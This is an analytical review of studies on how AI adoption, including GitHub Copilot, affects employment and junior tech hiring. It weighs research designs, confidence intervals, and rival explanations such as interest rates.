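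Rice and Guerrini address selection by pairing 1,296 adopters with companies in the same sector that never adopted AI and had similar size, profit margins and past growth. After ChatGPT's release, adopters' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than their partners'. Before the release, the difference was 0.3 points and not statistically significant. Rice and Guerrini conclude that AI has begun to replace labour, but the evidence for a change is weak because the two estimates differ by 0.35 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.5 if the estimates are independent.

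Matching also cannot correct for plans that do not appear in a company's financial accounts. If a company that already intends to cut staff starts telling investors about AI, the cuts will look like an effect of AI even though they were coming anyway. Three-quarters of listed technology companies mention AI, so the few left to serve as controls may be unusual businesses.

Researchers can avoid relying on a firm's own decision to adopt AI by using an instrument, which is something that shifts adoption and affects employment only through adoption. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues predict adoption at European firms from the adoption rates of similar American ones. This removes the European firm's own circumstances from the estimate, but a boom in the same industry on both continents could still raise both adoption and hiring.

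### What the 10 percent figure covers

*What is really happening to jobs*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI. This figure comes from the Ramp study and applies only to the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee. The brief says in one place that these firms drove the result, but later repeats the figure without that qualification. The estimate is 10.2 percent for these firms and −0.6 percent for the rest, so a simple average over all adopters is about 3 percent.

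Heavy spenders were also small, averaging 27 employees, compared with 193 at lighter spenders. Heavy spenders employed about 44,000 people in total before adopting, so a gain of 10.2 percent is about 4,500 jobs. Lighter spenders employed about 768,000, so a loss of 0.6 percent is about 4,600 jobs. These estimates assume that the percentages hold for firms of every size within each group. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, although the margin of error on the loss is about 24,000 jobs either way. The study therefore does not establish that adopters as a group added jobs.

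Growing firms may be more likely to count as heavy spenders because of how spending is measured. Kharazian and colleagues divide a firm's AI spending in the first three months by its headcount in the month before adoption. If a firm with 20 employees buys everyone a $30 licence, it spends $30 per head. If it soon grows to 30 employees and buys licences for them all, it spends $45 per original employee. The estimated gain in headcount was only 2 percent after three months, so early hiring alone cannot have moved many firms into the heavy-spending group. But a firm that plans to expand may also buy AI before it hires.

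The size of the later gains is another reason for doubt. Heavy spenders paid an average of $34 per employee a month for AI, or about 0.3 percent of their average salary. Eighteen months after adoption, their headcount was an estimated 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. A firm's growth prospects would more easily explain such a large difference, although AI could have an effect out of proportion to its cost. Heavy spenders' headcount also differed significantly from the control group's in 3 of the 11 months before adoption that Kharazian and colleagues tested.

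The most relevant estimate for technology firms is for the information sector, which includes many software and internet companies. Heavy spenders there had 13.4 percent more staff and showed none of those warning signs before adoption. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 27 percent. No other sector had a statistically significant gain.

Two of the study's three authors work for Ramp, and the third works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the workforce data. HCAMag's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else* describes Ramp as an "AI finance platform", and Ramp benefits if companies buy more through it. The paper's advice that young people choose employers that use AI goes beyond its evidence. HCAMag also reports that "entry-level hiring" rose 12 percent, but the study measured entry-level headcount, not hires.

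### Light users and hidden users

If adopters barely use AI and the control firms use it too, the comparison will find little difference even if AI has a large effect. Both problems are common. Baslandze and colleagues found that most American companies made only shallow use of AI, mainly through subscriptions. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 700 small and medium-sized British firms, in which over half used AI but only about one in ten had a system tailored to their business.

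Control firms' use is often unofficial. At Danish workplaces that had no AI policy, training or company chatbot, 41 percent of workers had still used a chatbot for work, and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged it, the shares were 76 and 18 percent. Write *b* for the effect of AI at a workplace where everyone uses it, and assume that the effect grows in proportion to the share of users. The comparison then measures

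*b* × (0.76 − 0.41) = 0.35*b*.

Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings and recorded hours. But AI use differs between their groups by 35 percentage points, so full use could still have an effect of about 6 percent (2 divided by 0.35). If only daily use matters, the difference is 11 percentage points, and the effect could be as large as 18 percent. Raymond and Dillon likewise note that unrecorded AI use at control firms would pull their estimates towards zero.

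Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in employment, job creation or the mix of people hired, which seems to contradict the Danish central bank's study. But their records end in December 2024, less than two years after the 2023 adopters in the central bank's study began using AI. They also compare workplaces by whether the employer encouraged chatbots, not by when the firm first used AI. Bonin and colleagues agree that adoption explains little of the wider trend, attributing only about a quarter of the job losses in exposed industries to it.

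### Early changes, freelancers and rivals

A firm may change its hiring before it appears to have adopted AI. Suppose a company hires 100 people a year, cuts this to 90 because it expects to buy coding agents, and buys them a year later. If it keeps hiring 90 a year, a comparison that starts from the year before the purchase shows no effect. The opposite error occurs when a firm recruits a team to prepare for AI, because hiring is then unusually high just before adoption and its return to normal looks like a cut.

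Headcount also excludes work that firms buy from outsiders, so comparing headcount understates the loss of work. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied companies that replaced online freelancers with AI. According to a summary by Kharazian and colleagues, for each dollar these companies cut from freelance spending, they spent about three cents more on AI.

Adopters can also affect the firms they are compared with. If AI helps a software company win a contract from a rival, the company may add ten jobs while the rival cuts ten. The comparison then shows a gain of 20 jobs although the market has gained none, which makes AI look better for employment than it is. The opposite happens if an adopter turns away ten graduates and its rivals hire them. The comparison then shows a loss of 20 jobs, although all ten graduates found work at other firms.

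### Total employment and junior employment

Separating total employment from junior employment resolves several of the apparent conflicts. Liu and Webber looked only at total job postings, from September 2023 to November 2025. They estimate that a firm with an average share of AI-related adverts posted 0.13 percent more jobs after one month, 0.04 percent more after six months and no more after a year. They regard this as no effect and do not attribute even the small increase to AI.

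Liu and Webber's comparison of 72 industries is much less precise. For an industry where 10 percent of firms use AI, the six-month estimate is compatible with anything from a 4 percent fall in job postings to a 3 percent rise. They also point out that employers may have advertised fewer jobs in some occupations and more in others.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used online résumés to study junior and senior staff separately. From early 2023, junior employment fell at adopting firms relative to non-adopters, mainly because of slower hiring, while senior employment kept rising. This early start is a reason for caution, as was the immediate drop in hires that Tucker found. A firm that advertises for people to build AI into its business may also be moving towards specialist, senior staff for other reasons, which would exaggerate AI's apparent effect on juniors.

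In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) develop a framework for combining such results and apply it to data from 41 countries. They divide the effect of adoption into a productivity effect shared by the whole firm and a change in the tasks done by each type of worker. According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), senior employment at adopting companies rose 6.7 percent over five years and junior employment fell 3 percent.

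A company with 40 junior and 60 senior employees that changed by those percentages would end up with about 39 juniors and 64 seniors. Its total staff would grow by 2.8 percent, while the junior share would fall from 40 to 37.7 percent. The ratio of seniors to juniors would rise by 10 percent. The shared productivity effect cancels out of this ratio, so the rise reflects the change in tasks if the model is right and nothing else altered the ratio. The percentages cover five years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed, so they should not all be attributed to generative AI.

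Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School and Hyunjin Kim of INSEAD also found a lower junior share when they compared start-ups built around AI with other venture-backed firms, including companies from the start-up programme Y Combinator. Stan (2026) reports in *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* that the AI-native firms were 25 percent smaller and that entry-level workers made up a roughly 15 percent smaller share of their staff. The 15 percent is a difference in the makeup of staff, not a fall in hiring as the article's summary suggests. Together, the two differences mean that a typical AI-native firm would have about 36 percent fewer entry-level employees (0.75 × 0.85 = 0.64).

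These start-ups have no pre-AI period as a baseline, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of having the kind of founder who builds a company around it. The comparison would also be misleading if the AI-native firms were younger, since new companies are usually small and often start with experienced engineers.

| Study | Total employment or postings | Junior workers |
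|---|---|---|
| Liu and Webber | Almost no change in postings | Not measured |
| Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger | Not the main outcome | Fell relative to non-adopters |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Up if seniors are at least a third of staff | Down 3% |
| Koning and Kim | 25% smaller than other start-ups | Share of staff about 15% lower |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | No difference | No difference |
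| Bonin and colleagues | 11% further below trend than non-adopters | Not separated |
| Rice and Guerrini | Growth 0.7 points a year slower | Not separated |
| Kharazian and colleagues, heavy spenders | Up 10.2% | Up 12.0% |
| Kharazian and colleagues, lighter spenders | No clear change | No clear change in number; share down 0.5 points |

The growth in entry-level staff at heavy spenders is the hardest result to reconcile with the others. The definition of "entry-level" may explain part of it. Kharazian and colleagues count about half of all employees at firms that never adopted AI as entry-level, so the category extends well beyond recent graduates. A start-up could add entry-level sales and support staff while hiring no new graduates as programmers. But entry-level engineering staff also grew, by 6.3 percent, so the definition probably doesn't explain all of the growth.

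The results for small firms also conflict. Small American firms that spent heavily on AI grew faster than the control group, while small Danish adopters fell below their earlier growth trend. The American firms were mostly in technology, finance and professional services, and may have had more room to expand. But the most likely bias in each study would also exaggerate its result. The American gain would look too large if firms bought AI when they were already expanding, and the Danish loss would look too large if adopters had been growing unusually fast and would have slowed anyway.

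## Using contract dates to isolate the effect of an AI coding assistant

A simple comparison of firms that bought GitHub Copilot with firms that did not can make AI look either bad or good for employment. In Raymond and Dillon's data, technical hiring at adopters fell 10.1 percent relative to non-adopters after ChatGPT's release, while technical headcount at adopters rose 6.7 percent.

Both results come from a hiring boom that ended before Copilot went on sale to businesses. During 2021, monthly technical hiring at these firms rose from 2.5 to 3.0 percent of headcount, and in March 2022 it began to fall. Hiring rose more and then fell more steeply at companies that later adopted Copilot than at the rest.

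Two hypothetical firms each start 2021 with 1,000 engineers and lose 20 a month. The first hires 20 a month throughout, so its headcount never changes. The second hires 40 a month in 2021 and 20 a month from 2022 onwards, so it grows to 1,240 engineers by the end of 2021 and stays there. The second firm's monthly hires in 2023 are a third lower than their average over 2021 and 2022, down from 30 to 20, but its headcount is 5 percent higher than its average over those years, up from 1,185 to 1,240. If the second firm bought an AI tool at the end of 2022 and the tool had no effect, a researcher who estimated the effect by comparing the two firms would still attribute both changes to the tool.

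Measured from the month each firm bought Copilot, hiring was 5.1 percent lower after adoption and technical headcount was 1.8 percent higher. Both had been moving in those directions for a year before the purchase, so using the purchase date does not isolate Copilot's effect. In *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026) found that adopters were 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire software engineers in a given month, mainly because of entry-level hires. That association could also arise if growing firms buy AI first.

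### A contract date in place of a lottery

A lottery would avoid this problem. Suppose it gave half of all firms the chance to buy Copilot in January and made the other half wait a year. Some winners would decline, and some losers might find another way to get it. But the lottery would be unrelated to how fast a firm was growing, so if hiring in the two halves began to differ, the offer would be the likely cause. An instrument is a substitute for the lottery. It has to influence when firms adopt AI, be unrelated to their prospects, and affect their hiring only through adoption.

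Raymond and Dillon use a contract date as their instrument. All 5,414 firms in their sample already paid for GitHub Enterprise, a platform where companies store code, check changes and control who can see it. The platform is not an AI tool. About once a year, each customer has a scheduled review with GitHub's sales staff to adjust the number of licences and consider new products.

These reviews matter because engineers at large companies usually need approval from lawyers, security specialists and purchasing staff before they can install software. A review already brings these people together, so buying Copilot then takes less effort than starting a separate purchase. Even before Copilot existed, firms made most of their changes around reviews. The share of firms adding GitHub licences rose from about 10 to 40 percent in the two months surrounding one.

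Raymond and Dillon took each firm's next review date from GitHub's records from December 2022, the month before Copilot went on sale to businesses. Later decisions about buying Copilot therefore could not have affected these dates. They then compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs in the same month. Firms were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have Copilot six months after a review than they would have been without one, and 19.3 points more likely after twelve months.

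GitHub's licence records show who adopted Copilot and when. The hiring figures are less exact because they come from online career profiles collected by the data company Revelio Labs. Among the fifth of firms that file annual reports with the US regulator, yearly headcount changes in the profile data had a correlation of 0.58 with those in the reports. There were also errors in linking the licence records to the profile data. A reviewer checked 100 of the automatic matches and found that 17 were wrong. Later filters removed some bad matches, and any that remain would mostly hide an effect, because an unrelated company has no reason to change its hiring when a GitHub customer has a review.

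### What has to be true for the method to work

| Assumption | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Reviews lead firms to adopt sooner | Strong: the F-statistic is 30.7, and values above 23.1 suggest little bias from a weak instrument |
| Parallel trends | Without reviews, hiring at early- and late-reviewed firms would have changed in the same way | Similar staffing, growth and industries before 2023, though early-reviewed firms were larger |
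| No anticipation | Firms do not adopt Copilot or change their hiring because a review is approaching | Before a review, about 4% of remaining non-adopters bought Copilot each month, with no rise until the review month |
| Monotonicity | A review never makes a firm adopt later | No direct test |
| No carryover | Hiring depends on whether a firm has Copilot, not on how long it has had it | The design cannot test this |
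| Exclusion | Reviews affect hiring only through Copilot | Tests with earlier reviews and with accountants |

The firms differ in size because GitHub's sales staff, who earn more commission on bigger contracts, approached the largest customers early in the calendar year. The annual reviews stayed near those dates. Allowing large and small firms, or different industries, to follow separate trends changed the estimated effect on technical hiring by less than one percentage point.

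The choice of comparison firms raises another doubt about parallel trends. Because reviews come about once a year, most firms had theirs during 2023. A firm reviewed in March 2023 reaches its one-year mark in March 2024, when the only firms still waiting for a review are those with an unusually long gap between reviews. The one-year results therefore depend on a comparison group that is probably small. Raymond and Dillon compared firms reviewed in the first half of 2023 with all the others, but this does not show whether that small group was typical.

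Monotonicity would fail if, for example, a security team rejected Copilot at a review and so stopped a manager who would otherwise have bought it a month later. This probably happens at some firms. Such cases would matter little if they were rare, but we can't tell from the data how rare they were. Reviews raised adoption on average, but they could still have delayed it at some firms.

Exclusion is the hardest assumption to defend. A firm deciding how many GitHub licences it needs may also be deciding how many engineers it needs, and some reviews may coincide with annual budgets. To check for this, Raymond and Dillon repeated the analysis as if each review had taken place a year earlier, before businesses could buy Copilot. They found no significant effect on hiring.

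That test is weaker than it sounds because it follows hiring for only two quarters, after which Copilot soon went on sale. The effect measured after the real reviews is largest in the third and fourth quarters. At two quarters, technical hiring was about 3 percent lower after the earlier reviews and about 5 percent lower after the real ones. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the test cannot distinguish between them. Raymond and Dillon plot hiring rates back to 2018, so a longer test based on an earlier year may be possible.

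A general budget cut or hiring freeze should also reduce hiring of accountants, but accountant hiring was about 4 percent higher a year after a review, which is not a significant change. In Raymond and Dillon's July 2026 slides, which present an earlier version of the study, hiring of financial analysts had not changed either. Copilot was the only AI product GitHub's sales staff sold, so firms were not also buying a general office chatbot at the same meeting.

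### From the effect of a review to the effect of Copilot

Raymond and Dillon measure hiring in natural logarithms, so a fall from 10 hires to 9 counts the same as a fall from 1,000 to 900. If the logarithm of hires changes by *x*, the number of hires is multiplied by *e*^*x*. For small changes, *x* is close to the proportional change, so −0.073 means a fall of 7.0 percent. For larger changes the two differ more, so −0.340 means a fall of 29 percent, not 34.

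In the fourth quarter after a review, the estimated change in technical hiring was −0.073. The average firm had been hiring about 55 technical workers a quarter, so a review lowered this to

55 × *e*^(−0.073) ≈ 51.

This is an average over all reviewed firms, and for most of them the review made no difference to whether they had Copilot a year later. Some would have bought it anyway, and others still had not. The review raised the share of firms with Copilot by 21.5 percentage points in the quarterly data. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the whole change must come from those 21.5 firms in every 100, so the effect on each of them is larger:

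−0.073 / 0.215 ≈ −0.340, and 55 × *e*^(−0.340) ≈ 39.

Copilot therefore reduced technical hiring by an estimated 29 percent at firms that adopted it because of a review (economists call these firms compliers). The table gives the same calculation for each quarter.

| Quarters after review | Effect of a review on hiring (logs) | Effect of a review on Copilot adoption (points) | Implied effect of Copilot on hiring | 95% confidence interval |
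|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | 5.7 | −31% | −74% to +42% |
| 2 | −0.050 | 10.7 | −37% | −70% to +9% |
| 3 | −0.063 | 16.1 | −32% | −64% to +5% |
| 4 | −0.073 | 21.5 | −29% | −61% to +9% |

The effect of a review grows over the year mainly because more firms adopt Copilot. The implied effect of having Copilot stays at around 30 percent throughout, but the intervals are so wide that the effect at each firm could grow or shrink over time.

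The best estimate from the quarterly data is a large fall in hiring, but every interval in the last column includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no fall. Monthly data give somewhat firmer evidence. In the twelfth month after a review, technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower, with an interval from 0.4 to 14 percent. That estimate implies a 34 percent fall at firms that adopted the assistant because of the review. Only the last two of the twelve months after the review show a statistically significant fall.

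Some of the results became less certain between versions. In the July slides, the estimated effect of Copilot was a 35 percent reduction in all software engineering hiring, with an interval that just excluded zero. In the November paper, the estimate is a 27 percent reduction, with an interval from a 59 percent fall to a 20 percent rise. The best estimates changed less than their statistical significance did, so a result that barely passes or barely fails the usual significance test is not settled.

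Average technical hiring across the whole sample also fell by 29 percent, from 55.3 hires a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. This is the actual change from all causes, at adopters and non-adopters combined. Its match with the estimated effect of Copilot, the fall from 55 hires to 39, is a coincidence and does not mean that Copilot caused the whole decline.

A few very large employers pull the average above the typical firm's level, while the logarithms give every firm equal weight. The average taken in logarithms is equivalent to about six technical hires in a month when a firm hired anyone, compared with a simple average of about 18. Applying the 29 percent to 55 hires assumes that the biggest recruiters responded in the same proportion as everyone else.

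### Which engineers firms stopped hiring

Copilot helps people write code, so its effect should depend on how much of a job is coding. To measure that share, Raymond and Dillon used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate how much of each job consisted of writing, testing, explaining or fixing code. The estimates were based on descriptions workers had posted of jobs they began between 2018 and 2022, and the model was not given the job title or the employer. The estimates averaged 47 percent for software engineers, 36 percent for application developers, 33 percent for data engineers and 22 percent for quality-assurance engineers. The other four technical roles ranged from 19 percent for infrastructure engineers to 5 percent for design engineers.

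Hiring fell in junior jobs with a lot of coding. Neither the amount of coding nor seniority predicted the fall on its own. After a review, junior hiring in the four roles with the most coding fell by about 16 percent relative to junior hiring in the other four. The 95 percent interval is 7 to 25 percent, which makes this one of the study's firmest results.

It also makes the exclusion assumption easier to believe. To produce the same result, a budget cut or hiring freeze that coincided with contract reviews would have had to reduce hiring of junior programmers but not of junior systems engineers or experienced programmers. In a separate test within firms that hired both junior and experienced staff in the same role, the ratio of junior to experienced hires also fell more in roles with more coding.

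At firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by an estimated 40 percent, with an interval from a 72 percent fall to a 1 percent rise. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in hiring of experienced software engineers. Their estimate is a 15 percent fall, but it is also imprecise, with an interval from a 56 percent fall to a 64 percent rise. The evidence that hiring of juniors in coding jobs fell relative to hiring of other technical workers is therefore stronger than the evidence that experienced hiring held steady.

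AI tools can reduce the number of junior engineers a firm needs, even though experiments have found that these tools help novices most. If a tool doubles a junior engineer's speed, the same work needs half as many juniors. Junior engineers often receive small, well-defined coding tasks that someone else can check, and an experienced engineer with Copilot may now find it quicker to do such a task than to delegate it. Experienced engineers also design systems, judge what users need and take responsibility for the result, which Copilot could not do for them. The data do not show how much of the fall came from faster juniors, from less delegation, and from managers' expectations.

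Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most coding. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot reduces this share to 52 percent. Only part of the drop comes from less hiring in those roles, because their estimates also imply that junior hiring in the other four roles rose by about 40 percent. If hiring in the other four had stayed flat, the share would have fallen to about 61 percent. The paper gives no margin of error for the 52 percent, so a graduate should be cautious about concluding that openings in systems or security engineering have multiplied.

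#### More qualified experienced engineers

The experienced software engineers that firms hired after a review had better qualifications on paper. On average, they had finished their bachelor's degree 1.3 years earlier than such hires otherwise would have, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. The qualifications of junior engineers did not detectably change. Firms hired about 13 percent fewer experienced engineers from outside, but the number of posts they filled with people who had worked for them in the previous year did not change significantly.

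These figures are effects of a review, and Raymond and Dillon do not convert them into effects of adoption. The converted effects seem implausibly large. Over the third and fourth quarters, a review raised adoption by about 19 percentage points. If Copilot explains the whole change, then at firms that adopted because of a review, the average experience of experienced hires must have risen by nearly seven years (1.3 / 0.19), from a usual 8.7, and the share with graduate degrees by about 25 points, from around 35 percent.

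Changes that large within a year are hard to believe, though their direction may be right. Chance may have exaggerated the estimates, or reviews may affect hiring other than through Copilot. The lower end of the confidence interval for experience, about one and a half extra years, is more plausible. The education data are also incomplete, with the year of the degree missing for around half of all jobs.

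### Departures, headcount and offshore hiring

Firms seem to have opened fewer positions, rather than had trouble filling them. A year after a review, they had about 14 percent fewer technical vacancies advertised, though this is significant only at the 10 percent level. How long adverts stayed up did not detectably change.

Separations did not rise significantly. At the average reviewed firm, they were 2.9 percent higher in the twelfth month after a review, and the interval excludes rises above about 12 percent. For firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, the quarterly estimate is a 17 percent rise, with an interval from a 28 percent fall to an 89 percent rise. The study therefore found no sign that Copilot led to layoffs, but it could have missed a sizeable increase at the firms that adopted it.

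Technical headcount was 1.6 percent lower a year after a review, which is also not statistically significant. This is close to the 2 percent or so by which the drop in hiring alone would reduce headcount. Raymond and Dillon calculate that their method could detect the gap only once it reached about 3.5 percent, which would take around two years at the same rate of hiring.

Companies might also have moved the work abroad. AI can help engineers in another country understand unfamiliar code and write to colleagues in a second language, which could make offshore staff more attractive. But firms may send abroad the kind of well-specified work that AI does best, so AI could also replace offshore staff. Raymond and Dillon examined hiring in India, the most common offshore location for their firms, and found no evidence of a shift towards it. A year after a review, technical hiring had fallen by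 about 6 percent in India and 3 percent in firms' home countries. The Indian estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a third, so it is weak evidence about offshoring in either direction.

### Which firms and which tools the results cover

The 29 percent figure applies to firms that had Copilot a year after their review but would not have had it by then without the review. They make up about a fifth of the firms reviewed. By June 2025, 62 percent of the sample had adopted Copilot. The effect on firms that would have adopted it without a review could be larger or smaller, because they may have started with a weaker version of the tool or had more new software projects to keep their engineers busy.

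Most of the firms are also unlike a typical software start-up. On average, the firms have 8,284 employees and are 47 years old, and all of them had a GitHub contract before Copilot went on sale. Only a quarter are in information technology, and Raymond and Dillon do not estimate the effect for that quarter separately. The study therefore offers direct evidence about technical jobs at large companies, but weaker evidence about companies whose main business is software. A firm that sells software might respond to lower coding costs by building more products, while a bank might keep the systems it has.

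The result may be consistent with the Danish study by Bonin and colleagues, which measured total employment and found that only adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff had a greater slowdown in growth than non-adopters. A fall from 55 technical hires a quarter to 39 is 16 people, or 0.2 percent of the workforce at the average firm in Raymond and Dillon's sample. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in a large company's total employment.

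The study does not estimate the effect on the whole economy. Graduates these firms turn away may find work elsewhere. But if many large firms cut junior hiring at once, there may be too few openings, and pay could fall for everyone competing for them.

Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub. Raymond, who is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, acknowledges a Microsoft Research fellowship. Microsoft could use a finding that Copilot saves labour to sell the product, but a finding that it shuts out graduates would be bad publicity, so it is unclear which result would suit the company. Replication is a more practical concern, because the licence and contract records belong to GitHub and nobody else can repeat the analysis without its permission. The current paper is dated November 6, 2026, so other economists have had little time to publish a response.

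The tools have also changed since the period studied. The data run to June 2025, but the estimates cover only the year after each firm's first review, mostly in 2023 and 2024, before coding agents spread. In September 2026, AI agents started more than 40 percent of all pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, up from 17 percent in March (Rojas 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Microsoft gave its engineers agents that work from the command line in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva 2026) estimates that engineers who used them completed about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have.

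More capable tools won't necessarily reduce hiring further. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that both coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but that the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, reviewing code took longer and more changes needed revision. A company using agents might therefore need fewer people to write code and more to check it. Raymond and Dillon's method could test this, because vendors also sell newer AI tools through existing contracts with scheduled reviews.

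## Ruling out other causes of the slump in tech hiring

Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out and ten months before businesses could buy GitHub Copilot. AI therefore cannot have started the slump, though it may have deepened it or delayed a recovery. Hiring also fell at the companies in Raymond and Dillon's sample that never bought Copilot, from 2.7 percent of headcount per month in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that economic contractions affecting whole occupations explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. Several things that happened at about the same time could have caused those contractions.

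### Boom, slump and partial recovery

| Period | Hiring and job postings | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Technical hiring surges | US interest rates are near zero |
| Early 2022 | US tech postings peak at more than twice their February 2020 level; technical hiring starts to fall in March | A new tax rule on software costs takes effect in January; interest rates start rising in March |
| Late 2022 | Nearly half of the fall in tech postings has already happened | ChatGPT comes out in November |
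| 2023 | Tech postings keep plunging | Copilot goes on sale to businesses in January; interest rates stop rising in the summer |
| 2024 to mid-2025 | Tech postings drift down to 36% below their February 2020 level | Interest rates start to fall; coding agents arrive |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Software postings recover to 27.5% below their February 2020 level | Congress reverses most of the tax rule in July 2025 |
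| Late 2026 | Demand for engineers stalls | Total US job openings reach their highest level since May 2024 |

The figures up to mid-2025 come from Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025) and cover software, IT support, data science and other technical jobs. The mid-2026 figure, also from Indeed Hiring Lab, covers only software development. For late 2026, *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that demand for engineers has stalled, based on data on more than 9,000 technology companies. In the wider economy, employers had 7.7 million openings in October, according to Inside INdiana Business' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026).

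The slump in tech hiring began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. That October, Fortune (2022) reported that tech was leading the decline in job postings on Indeed. But the hiring boom had been so large that tech employers were still advertising at least 30 percent more jobs when ChatGPT came out than before the pandemic. The later fall to well below the pre-pandemic level is harder to explain as a return to normal.

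So we need to explain both why tech postings crashed in 2022 and 2023 and why they have stayed low since. From late 2023 to mid-2025, they moved roughly in line with postings for jobs that AI can do little of, such as nursing and food service. If AI had been steadily replacing tech workers, tech postings should have fallen behind. However, Indeed Hiring Lab points out that without AI, tech postings might have recovered faster than the others.

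### Higher interest rates

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. Higher rates can reduce hiring at software companies because these companies pay engineers now for products that earn money years later. If a project will bring in $10 million in five years, that income is worth about $9.5 million today at an interest rate of 1 percent, but only about $7.5 million at 6 percent. If the engineers cost $8 million, the project makes sense only at the lower rate.

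The best-known case for interest rates as the cause of the slump comes from two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*. They analysed 238 million US job postings and found that postings for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as rates began to rise. They also argue that AI could not have changed staffing fast enough to explain the payroll data. Nearly half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Companies could not build ChatGPT into their own software until March 2023, and the version with security guarantees for businesses came out that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

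Exposed occupations may also be unusually sensitive to the economy. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations work in information, finance or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that these industries depend heavily on the cost of capital. Postings for exposed occupations also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

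To explain why young workers lost the most, they describe an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it stops hiring for a year and nobody leaves early, everyone gets a year older and no new 22-year-olds join. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while the older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move into them. A general hiring freeze can therefore look like a loss of junior jobs. They found limited support for this explanation in job postings, which fell roughly in parallel for junior and senior staff in exposed occupations. The support is limited because Lightcast, which supplied the data, infers seniority from job titles and descriptions and may count jobs open to graduates as intermediate.

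*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using claims for unemployment benefits. People in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk of claiming than other workers, but the gap began to narrow in early 2022. When the researchers did not account for interest rates, they estimated a large rise in risk for exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. That estimated rise almost disappeared when they allowed for the possibility that exposed occupations respond more strongly to interest rates.

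This result is weaker evidence about hiring than it first seems, because benefit claims record people who have lost jobs, and most of the evidence on AI points to firms hiring fewer people, not dismissing more. Graduates who never found a first job usually cannot claim benefits. The interest rate is also a single national figure, so any other pressure on exposed occupations that grew in 2022 and 2023 could produce a similar statistical fit. In a few states, including California and Washington, where many technology firms are based, the risk of unemployment for computer workers rose after ChatGPT's release. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out a role for AI there from timing alone.

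#### The reply from the payroll researchers

The payroll researchers' main argument against blaming interest rates is that the employment gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI kept widening long after rates peaked, and even after they began to fall. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that whatever is happening is not going away.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also tested interest rates directly in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, using earlier estimates by Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to rates. The occupations most exposed to AI are less sensitive to interest rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity changed the gap between the most and least exposed young workers only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points in the main sample of *Canaries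 in the Coal Mine*.

Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study by Zens and colleagues for the opposite view, because it found that workers whose tasks are easy to automate suffer more when interest rates rise. The disagreement is partly about what "exposed" means, since the routine work that older machines could automate differs from the writing and coding that generative AI can do.

The sensitivity scores are a poor measure of how interest rates affect technology firms. They are based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, as the payroll researchers acknowledge. They may not reflect what happens when investors stop funding software start-ups. A better test would compare technology firms that depend on outside money with profitable ones that don't need it.

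The continued widening of the gap is not decisive either. In the example of equal numbers at every age, suppose hiring drops by 20 percent in one year and then stays at the lower level. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 5 percent of its original size each year for four years, until everyone in it was hired after the drop. A single drop in hiring in 2022 could therefore widen the gap until 2026. In practice the widening would end sooner, because many people start such jobs at 23 or 24. But if the gap is still growing in late 2027, a one-off shock in 2022 will be a very poor explanation.

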